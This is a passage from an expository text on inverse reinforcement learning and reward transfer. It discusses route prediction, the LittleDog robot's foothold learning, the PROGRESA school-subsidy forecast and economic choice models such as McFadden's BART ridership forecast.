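The ranking also depends on the measure. The per-road reward produced good routes but very inaccurate probabilities for the alternatives. Its average loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the actual routes, was 26.7 under RHIP, against 3.9 for the linear reward and 2.9 for the combined one. The linear reward is therefore a better choice than the per-road one for estimating the probability that a driver will use a given street.

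Some of the exceptions correct errors in the map rather than reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The per-road reward learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections improve predictions while the map is wrong. If somebody fixes the map but keeps the old reward, the Nottingham bonus could make the road look better than it is. The reward has absorbed the map's error, much as the action-dependent rewards in earlier sections absorbed the environment's dynamics.

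Only the general features can be reused in another region, because the per-road adjustments apply to specific roads. The researchers tested the reward learned in each region on the others and found that it was less accurate there. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences and train a separate reward for each region. Alternatively, the same features may describe different driving conditions in different places. A road with the same speed limit and surface may be pleasant in Cologne and jammed in Cairo, and a reward that doesn't include congestion would need different weights in the two cities even if drivers wanted the same things.

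The study includes no copied policy, for practical reasons. A reward needs one number for each possible turn, whereas a policy needs a separate set of choices for every destination. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three options at the end of each, a reward needs 3,000 numbers and a table of copied actions needs 3 million. Google can also compute the reward of every road once, store it and answer requests with a fast route search, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route. These are advantages of rewards when goals keep changing, but they don't show how accurate a well-designed copying method would have been.

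### A robot on a harder board

Robots allow a more direct test, because anyone can see whether a robot crosses rough ground without falling. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a small four-legged robot called LittleDog to cross boards of irregular terrain. A typical board varied in height by 12 centimetres, and the robot's legs were only 15 centimetres long, so it had to choose each foothold carefully.

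The reward was linear and depended only on the state. Its features included the slope and roughness of the ground around each foot and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet on the ground. There were 25 features, according to lecture slides on the work of Abbeel and Ng. The robot planned in two stages, first a path for its body and then footsteps along that path. The reward for a body position was the average reward of the footholds near it, so both stages shared the same weights w.

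Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate a whole crossing foot by foot. Kolter and colleagues instead drew one body path across an easy board, and corrected 20 poor footsteps by marking where the foot should have gone. Each correction says that the marked foothold s' is better than every other foothold s'' within reach:

w·φ(s') ≥ w·φ(s'') + 1 − ξ,

where ξ ≥ 0 allows for some inconsistency in the advice. The learner minimized the squared length of w plus a penalty on the ξ terms, which favours small weights over sparse ones.

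Correcting a robot's footsteps avoids much of the ambiguity of ordinary demonstrations. Kolter and colleagues treat each correction as information about immediate reward alone, which removes the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. This works if the teacher really does judge each foothold by itself.

Collecting all the advice took about ten minutes. The table gives the time in seconds to cross the easy training board and a much harder board that the learner had not seen.

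| Advice used | Training board | Harder board |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 | 45.7 |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 | fell |

With both kinds of advice, the robot took only about four seconds longer to cross the harder board than the easy one. With footstep advice alone, it still got across, but by a roundabout route. Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of those attempts did significantly better than the learned controller.

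This is convincing evidence that a simple reward can work on a new layout, though it comes from only one training board and one test board. It is less clear that inferring a reward was essential, because a copied policy could also score footholds by their features and pick the best one, and the experiment didn't test such a policy. The reward's distinct contribution was to let the robot add up rewards along a path and look five steps ahead.

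A linear reward could carry over from board to board partly because engineers had already solved sensing, balance and recovery in the rest of the system. *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes a later version that crossed terrain it had not encountered until run time. This version received scanned three-dimensional models of the terrain and tracked the robot with a motion-capture system, so it had nearly perfect information about its surroundings. It also replanned within one or two control cycles when a foot slipped. In the official tests, the software received a label for the type of terrain, which hand-written rules used to choose between a slow walk, a trot and special manoeuvres.

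### Forecasting the effect of a school subsidy

Economists have a counterpart to IRL called dynamic discrete choice, in which they call rewards utilities. In a well-known early example from 1987, John Rust inferred a maintenance manager's costs from when the manager replaced bus engines. The two methods are so close that *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) derives maximum-entropy IRL as a special case of an economic model of drivers' routes.

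A Mexican school subsidy, PROGRESA, provided one of the best tests of this approach. Starting in 1997, it paid poor rural families whose children attended school at least 85% of the time. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) fitted a model of family decisions using only data from before the programme began, then compared its forecasts with the trial. The figures below come from an earlier version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003).

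In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and which of their children will go to school, work for pay or stay at home, looking ahead until the wife is 59. No family in the data had ever received a subsidy, and school had no direct cost that varied between families, so Todd and Wolpin relied on children's wages instead. Suppose a child could earn 6,000 pesos a year and the subsidy for attending school is 2,000. The family's income rises by 2,000 if the child goes to school and by 6,000 if the child works. An unsubsidized family faces the same choice if it is 2,000 pesos richer and its child could earn only 4,000. The choices of families whose children had poor job prospects therefore showed how other families would respond to a subsidy.

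This argument restricts the reward function by assuming that a peso from a subsidy matters to parents exactly as much as a peso from a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin couldn't check this with data from before the programme. They mention an alternative model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago in which the two kinds of income can affect schooling differently, but estimating it requires data from families who received the subsidy.

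The table shows the results for children aged 12 to 15, the group most likely to leave school. The trial gives three estimates of the effect: subsidized villages compared with control villages, subsidized villages before and after the subsidy, and the difference between the changes in the two groups.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
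| Effect, predicted attendance minus actual attendance without the subsidy | 6.4 to 10.1 points | 7.7 to 10.8 points |
| Effect, model with the subsidy minus model without it | 11.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Effect measured in the trial | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The forecasts of attendance with the subsidy were within a percentage point for both sexes, but for boys this was because two errors cancelled. The model predicted that about 65% of boys in the subsidized villages would attend without the subsidy, whereas 72.5% of boys in the control villages attended, and it overestimated the subsidy's effect on boys by a similar amount. Its forecasts of the effect on girls were good. The forecasts were worst for boys who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. Todd and Wolpin predicted that their attendance would rise by 14 to 19 percentage points, and the trial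 found gains of between 1 and 6.

The trial's estimates are imprecise because this part of the study included only 262 boys in subsidized villages and 182 in control villages. With those sample sizes, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 4 points, even before allowing for similarities between children from the same village. Todd and Wolpin also restricted their model to families without land. In the full sample, the subsidy affected boys about as much as girls, which is closer to what the model predicted.

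The forecast was possible because the model restricts how money enters the reward and assumes that parents' preferences stay the same when the subsidy arrives. It should not count as a success for rewards with few parameters, because the utility function has about 50 numbered coefficients, many of which take a different value for each of three types of household. Researchers could not have made a forecast from a utility function with far fewer parameters but a separate, unknown value for subsidy income.

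Todd and Wolpin then used the model to evaluate policies that the trial had not included. For example, they predicted that paying only for grade 6 and above, and raising those payments to keep the total cost the same, would increase the gain in average schooling by about a quarter. Forecasts like this are the main reason to infer a reward when a randomized trial is available. But any errors in the model carry over to the forecasts, including any exaggeration of how strongly boys respond.

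### Inferred preferences against descriptive forecasts

The subsidy study had no copying baseline, because the data contained no past variation in subsidies from which a purely descriptive model could extrapolate. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier studies that made this comparison. In one, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise examined a firm that offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire in 1982. They fitted models to earlier data and forecast how many workers would leave. A model of forward-looking workers forecast better than a probit, a standard statistical formula that relates the probability of leaving directly to a worker's circumstances.

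Keane and Wolpin's comparison was less one-sided. They fitted models to the careers of men aged 16 to 26, then forecast the occupations of men aged 27 to 44. The model with inferred preferences forecast white-collar jobs better than the descriptive model did, but blue-collar jobs worse. They also tried a model with inferred preferences in which people ignore the future, and its forecasts were not credible. An inferred reward was useful here only with a suitable assumption about how far ahead people plan.

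In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict how many people would use BART, the rail system then being built around San Francisco. The usual method at the time was a "gravity model", which predicts travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden instead surveyed individual travellers and inferred how they weighed attributes such as cost, waiting time and distance to a stop. This was a simpler problem than IRL, since each trip was a single choice and not a sequence. But it used the same idea about transfer, that knowing how people weigh attributes, and not just which transport they use now, makes it possible to predict their use of a form of transport that doesn't exist yet.

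McFadden reports in Access Magazine that his team forecast BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and that in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%, which he attributes to loose gravity-model calculations and some boosterism. The official forecast is therefore a weak baseline, and predicting a single percentage is a small test.

McFadden also says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and how many would keep using buses once BART was running. The first error would tend to raise the forecast for BART and the second to lower it. The total was almost exactly right, but officials who used the same model to plan parking at stations and bus service to them would have provided too little of both.
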